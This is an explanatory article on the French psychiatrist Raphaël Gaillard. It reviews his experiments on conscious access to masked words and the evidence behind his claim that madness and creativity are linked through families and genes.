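# Raphaël Gaillard on consciousness, madness, creativity and the difference between humans and machines

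## Who is Raphaël Gaillard, and what did the experiments on consciousness find?

Raphaël Gaillard is a French psychiatrist and neuroscientist who heads a university psychiatry department at Sainte-Anne hospital in Paris. French readers know him mainly for two books. In *Un coup de hache dans la tête* (2022), he argues that madness and creativity are related, and in *L'Homme augmenté* (2024), he asks what happens to people as they make artificial intelligence part of their own thinking. Before writing these books, he spent years doing laboratory work on what happens in the brain when a person becomes aware of a word, and how much the brain does with a word that the person never notices.

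Gaillard began studying medicine in 1994 and also studied biology and chemistry at the École normale supérieure, a small and very selective Paris college. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors, he received his medical degree in 2004 and his doctorate in neuroscience in 2007. The neurologist Lionel Naccache supervised both theses. Stanislas Dehaene, a cognitive neuroscientist who works on reading and consciousness, was on the jury for the doctorate, and Gaillard regularly published with both men. He did postdoctoral work on ketamine at Cambridge and became a professor and hospital physician in 2012. His department has 190 beds and treats about 12,000 patients a year. The Académie française, the body that compiles the official dictionary of French, elected him on 25 April 2024. In the speech of welcome, *Réponse de M. Pascal Ory au discours de M. Raphaël Gaillard*, the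 historian Pascal Ory placed him in the line of Jean Delay, who also worked at Sainte-Anne and in 1959 became the first psychiatrist to join the Académie.

The experiments deal with conscious access, the moment at which information in the brain becomes available for a person to report and use. Philosophers distinguish this from phenomenal consciousness, which is felt experience, or what it is like to be in a mental state. When somebody reads the word "danger", a researcher can measure their ability to say it aloud, remember it and act on it. Those measurements don't directly explain why reading the word feels like anything.

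To study access, researchers need something that people see on some trials and miss on others, while as little else as possible changes. Masking nearly meets this need. A word appears for about 30 milliseconds (ms), then a row of meaningless symbols replaces it, and people report the symbols but no word. Without the mask, they read the word easily, even though it stays on the screen no longer. Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, put the threshold at about 50 ms. When the mask follows sooner than that, people miss what came before it.

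### Reading without seeing

Psychologists had argued since 1983 over whether people can understand a word without consciously seeing it. Gaillard and Naccache (2005), in *L’enregistrement de l’amygdale révèle un accès inconscient au sens des mots*, trace the dispute to A. J. Marcel, who reported that people recognised "tiger" as a word faster after a hidden "lion". Critics suspected that the participants had glimpsed the hidden words. Later experimenters ruled that out but met a second problem. Abrams and Greenwald had people repeatedly sort the visible words "smut" and "bile" as negative, and then found that a hidden "smile" pushed them towards the negative answer. The participants had learned to react to parts of the words' spelling, so the effect was not evidence that they had understood the hidden word. By 2005, only experiments with number words had overcome both problems.

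In *A direct intracranial record of emotions evoked by subliminal words*, Naccache, Gaillard and colleagues (2005) recorded brain activity directly instead of relying on behaviour. Doctors had already placed electrodes in or near the amygdala, a brain structure that responds to threat, in three women with drug-resistant epilepsy to find the source of their seizures. On some trials, a word was hidden by showing it for 29 ms between two 71 ms masks, and the patients had to judge whether it was threatening, guessing if necessary. On other trials, the researchers left out the second mask so that the word was visible. They used separate lists of 92 words for hidden and visible trials, so patients could not learn a response to a visible word and repeat it when the same word was hidden.

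The patients' guesses about the hidden words were no better than chance, and afterwards they recognised none of the words. Twelve healthy volunteers did no better. Yet threatening and neutral hidden words produced different voltages at five of the ten amygdala electrodes, including at least one in each patient, starting about 800 ms after the word. For visible words, the difference appeared at around 500 ms. Gaillard and Naccache thought the delay might reflect the route the words take to the amygdala. A frightened face may reach it by a short path below the cortex, but a written word first has to pass through the cortical stages of reading.

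The result comes from only three patients, but it is hard to dismiss because the timing agreed among them and neither the length nor the frequency of the words could explain it. Still, the hidden words did not affect the patients' behavior, and one could fairly ask whether such a faint trace of meaning matters.

In *Le contenu émotionnel des mots peut moduler leur accès à la conscience*, Gaillard, Del Cul and colleagues (2006) next studied that question in healthy people, in groups of 12 and 24. They varied the interval between word and mask from 33 to 100 ms, which kept the words near the threshold of consciousness. Earlier work had suggested that emotional words reach consciousness more easily, but people had usually seen those words clearly beforehand and might simply have remembered the emotional ones better. So half the words began visible and became harder to see from block to block,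 while the other half began hidden and became easier to see. In a middle block, where both halves were masked identically, people read more of the words they had seen earlier, and more threatening words than neutral ones. The two effects did not interact, so the advantage of threatening words held even for words that nobody had yet seen in the experiment.

When people misread a word, they were more likely to name a negative word if the real one was negative. A general bias toward negative answers would not produce that pattern. The threatening word also had the same advantage in pairs that differ by a single letter, such as *hache* (axe) and *vache* (cow), so visual differences are an unlikely cause. However, near the threshold a person may consciously see a few letters and fill in the rest, in which case the meaning comes partly from conscious guesswork.

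It is still unclear how far people process the meaning of words they don't consciously see. *Emotion in Chinese Words Could Not Be Extracted in Continuous Flash Suppression* (2019) reports no sign of the effect with another method, in which changing patterns shown to one eye keep the other eye's image out of awareness. By contrast, *Unaware processing of words activates experience-derived information in conceptual-semantic brain networks* (2025) reports brain-imaging evidence that unseen words engage networks for meaning. Unconscious processing seems able to reach a word's meaning under some conditions, but how often it does so outside the laboratory is unknown.

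In *Direct Intracranial, fMRI, and Lesion Evidence for the Causal Role*, Gaillard, Naccache, Pinel and colleagues (2006) studied where reading begins in more detail by testing one patient before and after epilepsy surgery that removed a small piece of cortex from the underside of the left hemisphere. Before the operation, the patient read normally, and electrodes showed that the area responded quickly to words, including hidden ones. Afterwards, the patient read much worse but could still recognize faces, houses and tools as before, and brain scans showed that only the responses specific to words had disappeared. Scientific American's *Controversial Theory Linking Reading Ability to Specific Brain Region Gets a Boost* adds that six months later the patient still needed roughly 100 ms more for each extra letter in a word.

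One case is limited evidence about brains in general, but later work supports the conclusion. In *Intracerebral Electrical Stimulation of the Left Occipito-Temporal Cortex Induces Pure Alexia*, Marchive, Angelini and colleagues (2025) temporarily disrupted reading by passing current through this part of the cortex. The area also responded to words the patient did not see, so although normal reading depends on it, its activity alone does not make a word conscious.

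### What changes when a word becomes visible

Global workspace theory is one account of what else the brain needs. Bernard Baars proposed the original version, and Dehaene, Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux turned it into a model of the brain. In the model, many specialised networks work side by side without awareness. A sight becomes conscious only if three conditions hold. Visual areas must encode it. The signal must be strong enough, and last long enough, to reach a second network that extends into the parietal cortex and, at the front of the brain, the prefrontal cortex. The visual areas and this network must then lock into self-sustaining activity across the brain, which the theorists call ignition. The information is then available to many other systems at once.

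In *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* (2009), Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues tested this with ten epilepsy patients and 176 recording sites. The procedure was nearly the same as in 2005, except that blank screens sometimes replaced the words. The researchers subtracted the response to a blank from the response to a word, which removed the effect of the masks. Patients sorted visible words well but performed at chance on hidden ones.

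For roughly the first 200 ms, the two kinds of trial looked much alike, with a wave of activity running forward from the visual areas whether or not the patient saw the word. After that, the responses to words that patients saw differed in four ways from the responses to words they didn't see.

The first was a lasting change in voltage. Hidden words produced a detectable response at 24% of the sites, lasting 60 ms on average, while visible words produced one at 69% of the sites, lasting 378 ms. The responses to visible and hidden words began to differ at about 215 ms at the back of the brain, 275 ms in the temporal lobe and 347 ms in the frontal lobe. In the frontal lobe, 18 of 19 sites responded to visible words and about a third of them to hidden ones.

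The second measure was power in the high-gamma band (50 to 100 cycles per second). Hidden and visible words both raised it between 100 and 200 ms, so a burst of gamma activity does not prove awareness. The rise from hidden words had nearly faded by 300 ms, while the rise from visible words grew stronger and continued to 500 ms, together with a drop in slower rhythms.

The third marker was synchrony between distant sites. In the patients, it occurred in the beta range (13 to 30 cycles per second), between 300 and 500 ms and only for visible words. The theory's computer simulations had suggested it would occur in the faster gamma range. A likely reason for the difference is that signals take too long to travel for fast rhythms to stay aligned over long distances.

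The last was Granger causality, a statistical measure of influence. The researchers predicted the signal at one site from its own recent past, then added the recent past of a second site and checked how much the prediction improved. An improvement suggests that the second site influences the first but doesn't prove it, since a third area could drive both. Between 300 and 500 ms, these links became more numerous across the brain for visible words, but not measurably so for hidden ones. They ran in both directions, with slightly more going from back to front, though this difference was statistically weak.

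Gaillard and colleagues concluded that the four measures reflect one event, a late state in which distant brain areas exchange information. The sequence is convincing for these patients and this task, but it is less clear that it isolates conscious access. People could perform the task only when they saw the word, so some of the late activity may come from deciding and answering. The 19 frontal sites came from two patients, and none lay in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which has a large role in the theory. Some results also fit the theory poorly. A quarter of the responses to hidden words still appeared 600 to 700 ms after the word, when they should have died away under the model.

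### The theory against a rival

The largest direct test of the theory was published in *Nature* in 2025. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, by the Cogitate Consortium, tested it against integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on how far the parts of a system act on one another as a single whole. Supporters of that theory look for consciousness mainly towards the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions beforehand. The consortium then showed 256 people clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and recorded their brain activity using three methods.

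The results contradicted predictions of both theories. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised with one another for as long as the picture lasted, and they did not. Workspace theory predicted a second ignition in the prefrontal cortex when the picture vanished, since the content of awareness changes at that moment too, but the consortium found almost no sign of one. The prefrontal cortex carried information about what kind of thing people saw, but little about some other details they plainly saw, such as which way a face was turned.

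This weakens the 2009 experiment less than the theory behind it. Everything in the 2025 test was visible, so the consortium did not compare seen with unseen pictures. Gaillard's words appeared and disappeared within 29 ms, too quickly to separate the brain's response to their appearance from its response to their disappearance. The finding that access goes with late, widespread activity stands, but the inference from it to what consciousness is looks weaker. Gaillard and his co-authors wrote that global availability "is what we subjectively experience as a conscious state", but they presented this as a postulate of the model, and nothing in their recordings tests it. Even a complete record of how a word spreads through the brain would not explain why we feel anything when it arrives, so the theory cannot easily settle whether a machine that worked the same way would feel anything.

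### Conscious access in schizophrenia

Gaillard, by then running a psychiatric service, applied the same framework to patients. With Lucie Berkovitch, a psychiatrist, and Dehaene, he reviewed the evidence in *Disruption of Conscious Access in Schizophrenia* (2017). Across the experiments, people with schizophrenia needed more favourable conditions, such as a longer gap before the mask, to report seeing something. But hidden stimuli seemed to influence them about as much as they influenced other people. The three researchers proposed that the early, unconscious stage of processing is largely intact in schizophrenia and that the illness disrupts the later stage, which depends on connections between distant brain areas.

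In 2021, Berkovitch, Dehaene and other colleagues looked for the connections themselves by measuring the masking threshold and scanning the long nerve tracts of 97 people, some healthy and others with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The threshold was higher in patients with a history of psychosis, a loss of contact with shared reality through delusions or hallucinations. It was also higher in people whose workspace tracts were in poorer condition. *Hallucinations*, a theoretical paper on schizophrenia, treats this as preliminary support for calling the illness a disorder of consciousness, but notes that other findings fit a disorder of attention. The correlation also cannot show that weak connections cause psychosis.

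The weaker half of the proposal is the claim that schizophrenia spares unconscious processing. *Is Schizophrenia a Disorder of Consciousness?* (2017) points to timing experiments in which patients have trouble following events a few milliseconds apart, at a level too automatic for them to notice. *The neural correlates of the visual consciousness in schizophrenia* (2020) gives evidence for both sides. Its 15 patients had a higher threshold than 19 healthy people, and at the point of conscious access they failed to activate the anterior cingulate cortex, which workspace theorists count as part of the network. But they also failed to activate a large set of areas when they did not see the stimulus, which is hard to reconcile with an intact unconscious stage. The raised threshold looks solid, but it is much less clear where in the chain of processing the trouble starts.

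## How does Gaillard connect madness with creativity?

*Un coup de hache dans la tête* begins with Gaillard's patients. In an opening passage that Ory quotes, Gaillard writes that he is driven by astonishment, "renewed every week", at madness. He reserves that old word, *folie*, for severe mental disorder, above all schizophrenia and bipolar disorder (alternating periods of depression and mania). The title means "an axe blow to the head" and comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher Denis Diderot, who wrote that great artists have a small axe blow to the head.

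In *Un coup de hache dans la tête* (2022), Gaillard argues that madness and creativity do not coincide but "are linked by a tie of kinship". Ory picks out this sentence as the book's thesis and takes "kinship" in its most literal sense. Drawing on recent studies, Gaillard argues that the creative tendency may lie with his patients' parents, children, brothers and sisters. On this view, our DNA makes us vulnerable to mental disorder and also enables us to create. The publisher's summary places Diderot in an older tradition, running from Aristotle on melancholy through the Romantics to the Surrealist manifesto, which came to treat madness as the normal condition of genius. Gaillard doesn't reject this tradition entirely, but he disputes it from his daily experience in a psychiatric hospital, where illness hampers his patients and makes them suffer.

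The claim that illness makes people creative leads to different predictions from Gaillard's kinship claim. If psychosis or mania produced creativity, it should be most common among patients, and successful treatment might take it away. Some people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder do stop taking their medication because they feel less creative on it. If Gaillard is right, creativity should be more common among relatives who never fall ill, and the illness itself may only hinder it. He also argues that the brain's power makes it vulnerable to mental illness, but the kinship claim doesn't depend on that.

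Lists of mad geniuses don't help test the link between madness and creativity. Dietrich (2014), in *The mythconception of the mad genius*, gives such a list, from van Gogh and Newton to Virginia Woolf, and attributes the idea to familiar errors of reasoning. Vivid cases come to mind easily, and people forget to ask how common mental illness is in everybody else. The best-known early studies were more systematic, but they too began with hand-picked people. Nancy Andreasen studied 30 writers at a workshop in Iowa, Kay Redfield Jamison studied 47 British writers, and Arnold Ludwig studied 1,005 eminent people through biographies reviewed in the *New York Times*. All three found high rates of mood disorder. Kaufman and Paul (2014), in *Creativity and schizophrenia spectrum disorders across the arts and sciences*, repeat the standard criticism that such samples are small and specialised and that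 the diagnoses rely on anecdote. Biographers may also prefer tormented lives to calm ones. This criticism seriously weakens the case for the mad genius, but it weakens Gaillard's case much less, because his main evidence comes from studies that started with patients and their families.

### The Nordic family studies

Ory jokingly says the book rests on a "Karlsson-Kiaga axis". He is referring to Jon Karlsson, who studied Icelandic families, and Simon Kyaga (spelled "Kiaga" by Ory), of the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm.

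In a 1970 study, Karlsson traced 486 male relatives of people with schizophrenia, all born in Iceland between 1851 and 1940. The relatives appeared in a listing of prominent people more often than other Icelanders. They were also more likely to have succeeded in creative work, though the numbers were small. Within one extended family, some branches had a lot of both schizophrenia and giftedness, and others had little of either. Gaillard's argument depends on this pattern. However, prominence isn't the same as creativity, and in a small country a well-known family might help its members into the listing.

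Kyaga studied far more people. Sweden gives every resident an identification number, which allowed his team to link hospital records, family trees and censuses. Their first study, in 2011, covered about 300,000 people who had been in hospital with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or depression between 1973 and 2003. The team compared each patient, and each relative without any of the three diagnoses, with ten people of the same sex and year of birth. They counted someone as creative if any census recorded them in an artistic occupation or a university teaching post.

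They reported the results as odds ratios. A group's odds of having a creative job are the number of people in it who have one divided by the number who don't, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Because creative jobs are rare, a ratio of 1.5 means they are roughly one and a half times as common in one group as in the other. People with bipolar disorder had a ratio of 1.35. The ratio was 0.98 for people with schizophrenia and 0.94 for people with depression, so neither group had more than its share of creative jobs. But the healthy parents of people with schizophrenia had a ratio of 1.55, and their healthy siblings had a ratio of 1.36. The difference mostly disappeared among more distant relatives.

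Kyaga, Landén and colleagues extended the work to 1,173,763 patients and more diagnoses in *Mental illness, suicide and creativity* (2012; in print 2013). The table gives the odds ratios for a creative profession. It excludes relatives who had the same diagnosis as the patient, but some of the remaining relatives may have had a different one.

| Patient's diagnosis | Patients | Parents | Siblings | Children |
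|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.75 | 1.51 | 1.26 | 0.92 |
| Bipolar disorder | 1.08 | 1.33 | 1.20 | 1.11 |
| Depression | 0.92 | 1.11 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Alcohol abuse | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Except for children, the schizophrenia row fits the kinship thesis well. Children share as much DNA with a patient as parents do, yet the children of people with schizophrenia were no more likely than others to do creative work. Growing up with a very ill parent may deprive them of the chance, but the registers can't show that. Gaillard's list of "parents, children, brothers and sisters" therefore holds for bipolar disorder but only partly for schizophrenia. The effect also extends beyond madness in his sense, since parents and siblings of people with anorexia had a ratio of 1.21, and siblings of people with autism 1.39. It does seem specific to creative work, as there was generally no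 such excess in accountancy, which the team included as a conventional profession.

The figures for relatives are also more reliable than those for patients, because the team had to leave out anyone with no recorded occupation. This excluded 47% of the people with schizophrenia but only 12% of their comparison group. Among siblings, it excluded 7%, against 5% of their comparison group.

Writers were the exception. Their odds of schizophrenia were 2.09 times those of other people, and their odds of bipolar disorder were 2.21 times as high. They also had more depression, anxiety, alcohol abuse and drug abuse, and their odds of dying by suicide were 1.49 times as high. In this one profession, madness and creativity coincide more often than chance would predict, which doesn't fit easily with Gaillard's formula.

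The exception may not hold outside Sweden. Biasi, Dahl and Moser (2024), in *The role of bipolar disorder and family wealth in choosing creative occupations*, studied 2.5 million people in the Danish workforce and found that those with bipolar disorder were 15% less likely to be writers. They were also 20% less likely to have any creative job, though 50% more likely to be musicians or composers. Different definitions probably explain part of the disagreement. The Swedish census term mostly covers literary authors, while the Danish category includes journalists and people in advertising and public relations.

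### How much difference does it make?

In *Artistic creativity and risk for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and unipolar depression*, MacCabe, Sariaslan and colleagues (2018) looked at what people had studied rather than at their jobs, because these illnesses often begin before a career does. Among 4,454,763 Swedes, those who had studied a core artistic subject, such as visual art, music or drama, had 1.90 times the odds of a later hospital diagnosis of schizophrenia and 1.62 times the odds of one of bipolar disorder.

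An odds ratio of 1.90 amounts to a small absolute difference in this population, where 50,288 people had studied a core artistic subject and 20,333 had schizophrenia. If the two were unrelated, about 230 people would belong to both groups. With an odds ratio of 1.90, the number is about 430, though this is approximate because the published ratio is adjusted for factors such as age and sex. That means about 9 in every 1,000 art students had schizophrenia, compared with 4 or 5 in every 1,000 other people. About 98% of people with schizophrenia had never studied art at this level.

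The differences are even smaller for relatives. Biasi and colleagues found that healthy siblings of people with bipolar disorder were 11% more likely than the general population to do creative work. About 15 in every 1,000 Danish workers have a creative job, so the figure for these siblings would be about 16 in every 1,000. A psychiatrist could meet patients' families throughout a career without noticing a difference that small.

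MacCabe and colleagues also compared siblings of whom only one had studied art. The one who had was still more likely to become ill, though the difference was somewhat smaller. This complicates Gaillard's view that madness appears in one member of a family and creativity in another, because here the same person has both, at least as an inclination. People who later develop schizophrenia go to art school more often than average but don't work in creative professions more often, perhaps because illness cuts their careers short. That would agree with what Gaillard sees in his patients. MacCabe and colleagues also accept that they can't rule out that early symptoms draw some people towards art before they are diagnosed.

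### Is the kinship in the genes?

Families share homes as well as DNA, so none of this shows that the connection is genetic. Power, Steinberg and colleagues (2015), in *Polygenic risk scores for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder predict creativity*, looked at DNA directly. To calculate a polygenic score, researchers count the genetic variants a person carries that are slightly more common in people with a disorder, giving more weight to those with larger effects. In Iceland, members of artistic societies and people in creative professions had higher average scores for both schizophrenia and bipolar disorder.

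Kolliakou (2016), in *Creativity's genetic similarity to schizophrenia and bipolar disorder*, reports that the result also held in Dutch and Swedish groups, and that the link persisted regardless of how long people had spent in education. It also didn't arise simply because creative people were more closely related to patients. Of all the evidence, this comes closest to supporting Gaillard's claim about DNA, but neither Ory nor the publisher's summary mentions it. Karlsson and Kyaga are the only Nordic researchers Ory names.

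The association is real but very small. If there were no link, a result as strong as the Icelandic one would turn up about five times in a million. That figure measures how sure we can be that a difference exists rather than its size, and with some 86,000 people even a tiny difference can be detected. Biasi and colleagues estimate that the scores explain less than 1% of creative employment. Abraham (2015), in *Madness and creativity*, calls the association modest and the press coverage a frenzy.

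A larger study published after Gaillard's book, *Neuropsychiatric polygenic scores are weak predictors of professional categories* (2024), also found only weak links. It compared polygenic scores for 17 traits with membership of 22 professional groups, using data from 421,889 people in Britain and the United States. In the strongest association, the odds rose by only 10% for each standard deviation of the score. The scores explained under 0.5% of the differences in profession, and almost nothing after adjustment for education and social position. That adjustment may remove some of the genetic effect, because genes could influence careers partly through education. The professional groups are also too broad to identify artists well, and polygenic scores capture only part of what people inherit, so the true overlap could be larger. Still, Gaillard's claim that the same DNA exposes us to illness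 and lets us create requires a much stronger connection than anyone has measured so far.

### Jobs, money and temperament

Nearly all these studies use a person's occupation or education to measure creativity. In *Great wits and madness*, an otherwise favourable comment on Kyaga's work, Jamison (2011) concedes that having a creative occupation isn't the same as being creative. The Swedish data count a lecturer who repeats the same course every year as creative, but not a nurse who writes good poems at night. Some people may also take up freelance artistic work because illness keeps them out of other jobs. Kyaga and colleagues point out that this can't easily explain the results for university posts, which require years of qualifications. Patients' parents and siblings were also more common in those posts.

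The answer depends on the measure. *An Updated Evaluation of the Dichotomous Link Between Creativity and Mental Health* (2022) describes a meta-analysis in which creative people had more mood disorders than others, yet people with mood disorders were no more creative than healthy people. Both findings can't be true of one population with one measure, since an association works in both directions. The samples or the measures must therefore differ, and the link appeared only when researchers measured creative behaviour and accomplishments. The evidence thus supports a narrower version of the kinship thesis than Gaillard's. Patients' relatives are somewhat more likely to work in creative professions, but whether they have more original ideas is largely untested.

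Family wealth is another possible explanation. Wealthy parents can pay for music lessons and support a child who earns little, and they may also find it easier to get a diagnosis. In Denmark, people with parents in the richest tenth were seven times as likely to do creative work as those with parents in the poorest tenth. But the siblings' advantage only changed from 11% to 12% when Biasi and colleagues accounted for parental wealth, so this objection does little to weaken the thesis.

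Upbringing is harder to rule out, because families with many books aren't always rich. In a 2011 study, Kyaga tried to separate the effects of upbringing and genes by comparing half-siblings. Half-siblings share the same amount of DNA whichever parent they have in common, but they usually grow up together only if that parent is their mother. For schizophrenia, the odds ratios were 1.26 for maternal half-siblings and 1.08 for paternal ones, but the sample was too small to tell whether the difference was real.

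The link may also run through personality. Carson (2014), in *Leveraging the "mad genius" debate*, favours a model of shared vulnerability, in which creative people and people prone to psychosis have some mental traits in common. One of these may be a weak filter on thoughts and sensations that most people ignore as irrelevant. This could help a painter combine them in unusual ways, but leave someone else unable to dismiss a delusion. Genetic research offers some support for a role for temperament. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A genome-wide association study of occupational creativity*, found that genes associated with creative work overlap with those for openness to experience, autism and *low* neuroticism, the last of which does not fit easily with the image of the tormented artist. If traits like openness explain the link, Gaillard can still speak of kinship, because a family can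 pass on such a trait for generations without anyone falling ill.

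## Why does Gaillard see mental illness as the price of being human?

The kinship claim is about families, but Gaillard also argues that humans as a species are prone to mental illness because of the same power that lets them think and create. According to the summary of his 2022 book, mental disorders are so common because they are the counterpart of what makes us human.

He sets out the reasoning most directly in an article for Le Quotidien du médecin, written in the late 2010s with a philosopher who advised the journal *Le Débat*. The article and the book's summary together suggest an argument in five steps:

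1. The human brain works with mental representations, which stand for objects whether or not the objects are present. I can turn a chair over in my mind when there is no chair in the room.
2. People can combine representations without limit. With a finite stock of words, for instance, a speaker can form endless sentences, including sentences about things that have never existed.
3. This partly frees thought from its surroundings and makes invention possible. To create a work, a person first has to represent the world in thought.
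4. The same freedom lets representations drift. If they drift even slightly, a person may soon be unable to tell them from the reality that others share, and may hallucinate or become deluded.
5. Mental illness is therefore a cost of what makes us human, and an "irreducible" one.

The article doesn't mention language when it discusses endless elaboration, but language shows how the second and fourth steps connect. "My neighbour is sending me messages through the television" has the same grammar as "My neighbour is sending me a parcel", and nothing in the wording marks the first as a delusion. In a 2024 interview with Le Quotidien du Médecin, Gaillard gives the example of Don Quixote, who has read so many romances of chivalry that he fights windmills.

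The conclusion is stronger than the first four steps support. They show that only a creature able to represent absent things can mistake a representation for a thing, so representation is a precondition of delusion. Calling delusion the *price* of representation also implies that we couldn't lower the risk of delusion without losing some of our power to represent, and perhaps that more of this power brings more risk. The argument gives no reason to believe either claim.

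Most people also seem to avoid the illnesses that Gaillard chiefly means by madness. He told the interviewer Premer, in *Moins on est connectés après l’avoir été, mieux on se sent…*, that schizophrenia affects 1% of people and bipolar disorder 2%. On those figures, about 97 people in 100 imagine and invent all their lives without either illness. A full explanation would have to cover why representations drift in so few people.

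The argument fits some illnesses better than others. A hallucinating person mistakes a representation for reality, but a depressed person may be brooding on a real loss. Gaillard puts the lifetime rate of depression at one in five, so the argument is weakest for one of the most common disorders. In the 2024 interview he offers a looser version, in which a brain this complex has "bugs". This version easily covers depression, but it would cover epilepsy just as well, and it drops the special connection with imagination.

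### Human and monkey neurons

For biological support, Gaillard cites in his 2022 book a finding that human neurons exchange more information than monkeys' neurons, but less reliably. The source is very probably a 2019 paper by Pryluk, Kfir and colleagues, *A Tradeoff in the Neural Code across Regions and Species*, whose results match that description. They compared recordings of 747 single neurons from seven people with epilepsy and five macaques. The neurons were in the amygdala and in the cingulate cortex, a region involved in decisions and in noticing errors.

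The team divided each recording into time slots of a few milliseconds and noted whether the neuron fired in each one. They calculated the entropy of the signal, which measures how unpredictable it is and therefore how much information it could carry. They defined efficiency as this entropy divided by the highest entropy possible for a neuron firing at the same rate. For example, a neuron that fires in one slot out of ten can carry at most 0.47 bits per slot, and only if it fires at unpredictable moments. If its signal carries 0.44 bits per slot, its efficiency is about 94%.

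They measured robustness by how closely pairs of neurons fired together and how often both fired in the same short patterns. The idea is that when neurons repeat each other's signals, the next part of the brain can respond faster and is less likely to miss them.

Human neurons were more efficient than monkey neurons in both regions, and cingulate neurons were more efficient than amygdala neurons in both species. Robustness showed the opposite pattern. The efficiency results held when the team compared only neurons with matching firing rates. Epilepsy is an unlikely explanation, because fewer than 6% of the human recordings came from places where seizures began, and excluding them didn't change the results.

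However, the differences are small, since efficiency was around 90 to 98% throughout, and only 122 of the neurons were human. The team never counted errors, so "less reliably" is an interpretation of the lower synchrony and overlap. Scientific American describes the trade-off as one between richness and speed, which would mean slower responses rather than false beliefs.

One result fits poorly with Gaillard's argument. Among pairs of monkey neurons, the more efficient pairs were less synchronised, as expected if efficiency trades off against robustness. Pryluk and colleagues found no such relation among pairs of human neurons. They call this preliminary and suggest that small human networks may be able to vary efficiency and robustness independently, which would be a further human advantage. If so, the trade-off is looser in humans, but Gaillard's argument requires a strict one.

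The study also provides little evidence about psychosis, because it did not compare people with and without a psychiatric disorder. The press release, reprinted by Neuroscience News as *All Too Human*, links the trade-off to anxiety, depression, post-traumatic stress, attention deficit disorder and autism, but doesn't mention psychosis. Even the explanation of anxiety is unsettled. In the paper, the amygdala's *high* robustness compared with the cortex makes fearful memories vague and hard to unlearn. In the press release, Rony Paz, the senior researcher, points to the human amygdala's *low* resistance to errors compared with the monkey's. Both could be true, but a theory that can explain anxiety by either more robustness or less doesn't predict much. To support Gaillard, researchers would have to show that the balance differs in people with psychosis and that this difference helps produce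 their false beliefs.

### How ketamine affects uncertain beliefs

Gaillard, the neuroscientist Valentin Wyart and others ran an experiment that comes closer to delusion. They gave healthy volunteers a low dose of ketamine, an anaesthetic that blocks the NMDA receptor, which neurons use to excite one another (Salvador, Arnal and colleagues, 2022, *Premature commitment to uncertain decisions during human NMDA receptor hypofunction*). Twenty people took part in the main experiment, and the team analysed the 18 who finished. Each did the same task once on ketamine and once on salt water, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which.

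On each trial, volunteers saw 4, 8 or 12 tilted bars, one after another, and judged which of two categories the series came from. The categories overlapped, so a single bar was only weak evidence. The experimenters adjusted the difficulty to keep people right about three-quarters of the time. After answering, volunteers could keep their answer or swap it for a lottery with known odds. Someone who often chose the lottery was probably unsure of their answers.

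Accuracy was similar in both sessions, at 76% on ketamine and 78% on salt water, but volunteers chose the lottery on 43% of trials with ketamine and 34% without it. Electrodes on the scalp showed that the brain registered the tilt of each bar normally. Ketamine weakened the signal for what the bar implied about the answer, especially when this conflicted with the answer the person eventually gave. This imbalance grew as the series went on. The researchers could also use brain activity to predict which hand a person would answer with. They could do this about 1.5 seconds before the response when the person was on ketamine, often before the signal to answer, but only in the last 0.4 seconds when the person was on salt water.

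Salvador and colleagues propose that ketamine makes people uncertain, and that people sometimes escape this by settling on an answer too early. They then take in evidence that agrees with the answer and discount the rest. In a computer model, a 5% chance of settling after each bar from the fourth onward was enough to reproduce the main effects.

This suggests how a delusion might form. Early in psychosis, people often report that the world feels strange and uncertain. Even a bad explanation would bring relief, and by ignoring whatever contradicts it they could gradually become certain of it. The researchers call this hypothesis speculative and say testing it will require patients at different stages of illness. The early commitment is itself an inference from the model and the brain recordings. The model also predicted that later bars would count for less in people's choices on ketamine,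 but they did not. The team suggests that ketamine also weakens memory for the earlier bars, which would hide the effect.

The experiment helps Gaillard's argument by offering a reason why a false belief might persist despite contrary evidence, which the idea of drifting representations doesn't explain. But the volunteers were judging bars in plain view, and the fault came from a blocked receptor. Nothing in the experiment suggests that a more powerful brain would be more likely to develop this fault.

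An earlier ketamine study, *Confidence and psychosis*, comes closer to making that connection. On ketamine, people learning the values of two cues seemed to keep doubting what they had learned, and unexpected results unsettled them more easily. With only two cues, this did little harm. The researchers expected the same fault to produce strange beliefs in complex settings, where people can hold several explanations and combine them. If they are right, a richer imagination would make the fault more dangerous. This is the best available mechanism for Gaillard's argument, but the experiment was too simple to test it.

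### Illness without a benefit, and illness in animals

Evolution can also maintain an illness that benefits no one. New mutations add harmful gene variants in every generation, and natural selection slowly removes them because carriers have fewer children. Biologists call the resulting equilibrium mutation-selection balance. If a variant harms everyone who carries it, its equilibrium frequency is roughly the mutation rate divided by the fraction by which it reduces carriers' number of children. For example, if a mutation arises in one of every 100,000 copies of a gene each generation and carriers have 10% fewer children, about one copy in 10,000 will carry the mutation at any time. If a thousand genes behaved this way, nearly one person in five would carry at least one such mutation.

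On this account, mental illness persists because the brain depends on many genes and each of them can go wrong. That agrees with Gaillard's remark about "bugs", since a more complex brain has more places where mutations can do harm. But on this account the harmful variants bring no benefit. The family studies of creativity would count against it only if patients' healthy relatives also had more surviving children, and having an artistic job doesn't show that.

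A monkey's brain also depends on many genes, so if complexity alone explained mental illness, monkeys should become mentally ill too. Captive animals of many species pace repeatedly, pull out their fur or injure themselves, so it's hard to claim that only humans become mentally disturbed. Delusions are harder to judge, because psychiatrists recognise them mainly from what patients say. The lack of a known case of schizophrenia in monkeys is therefore weak evidence that they can't have anything like it.

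Ketamine disturbs how monkeys weigh evidence. *The NMDA receptor antagonist ketamine impairs and delays context-dependent decision making* reports that neurons in the parietal cortex became more sensitive to irrelevant information, while neurons that detect motion worked normally. The monkeys' neurons started gathering evidence late, whereas the human volunteers seemed to stop too early, but the tasks were different. Monkeys therefore share at least part of the mechanism that may fail in psychosis.

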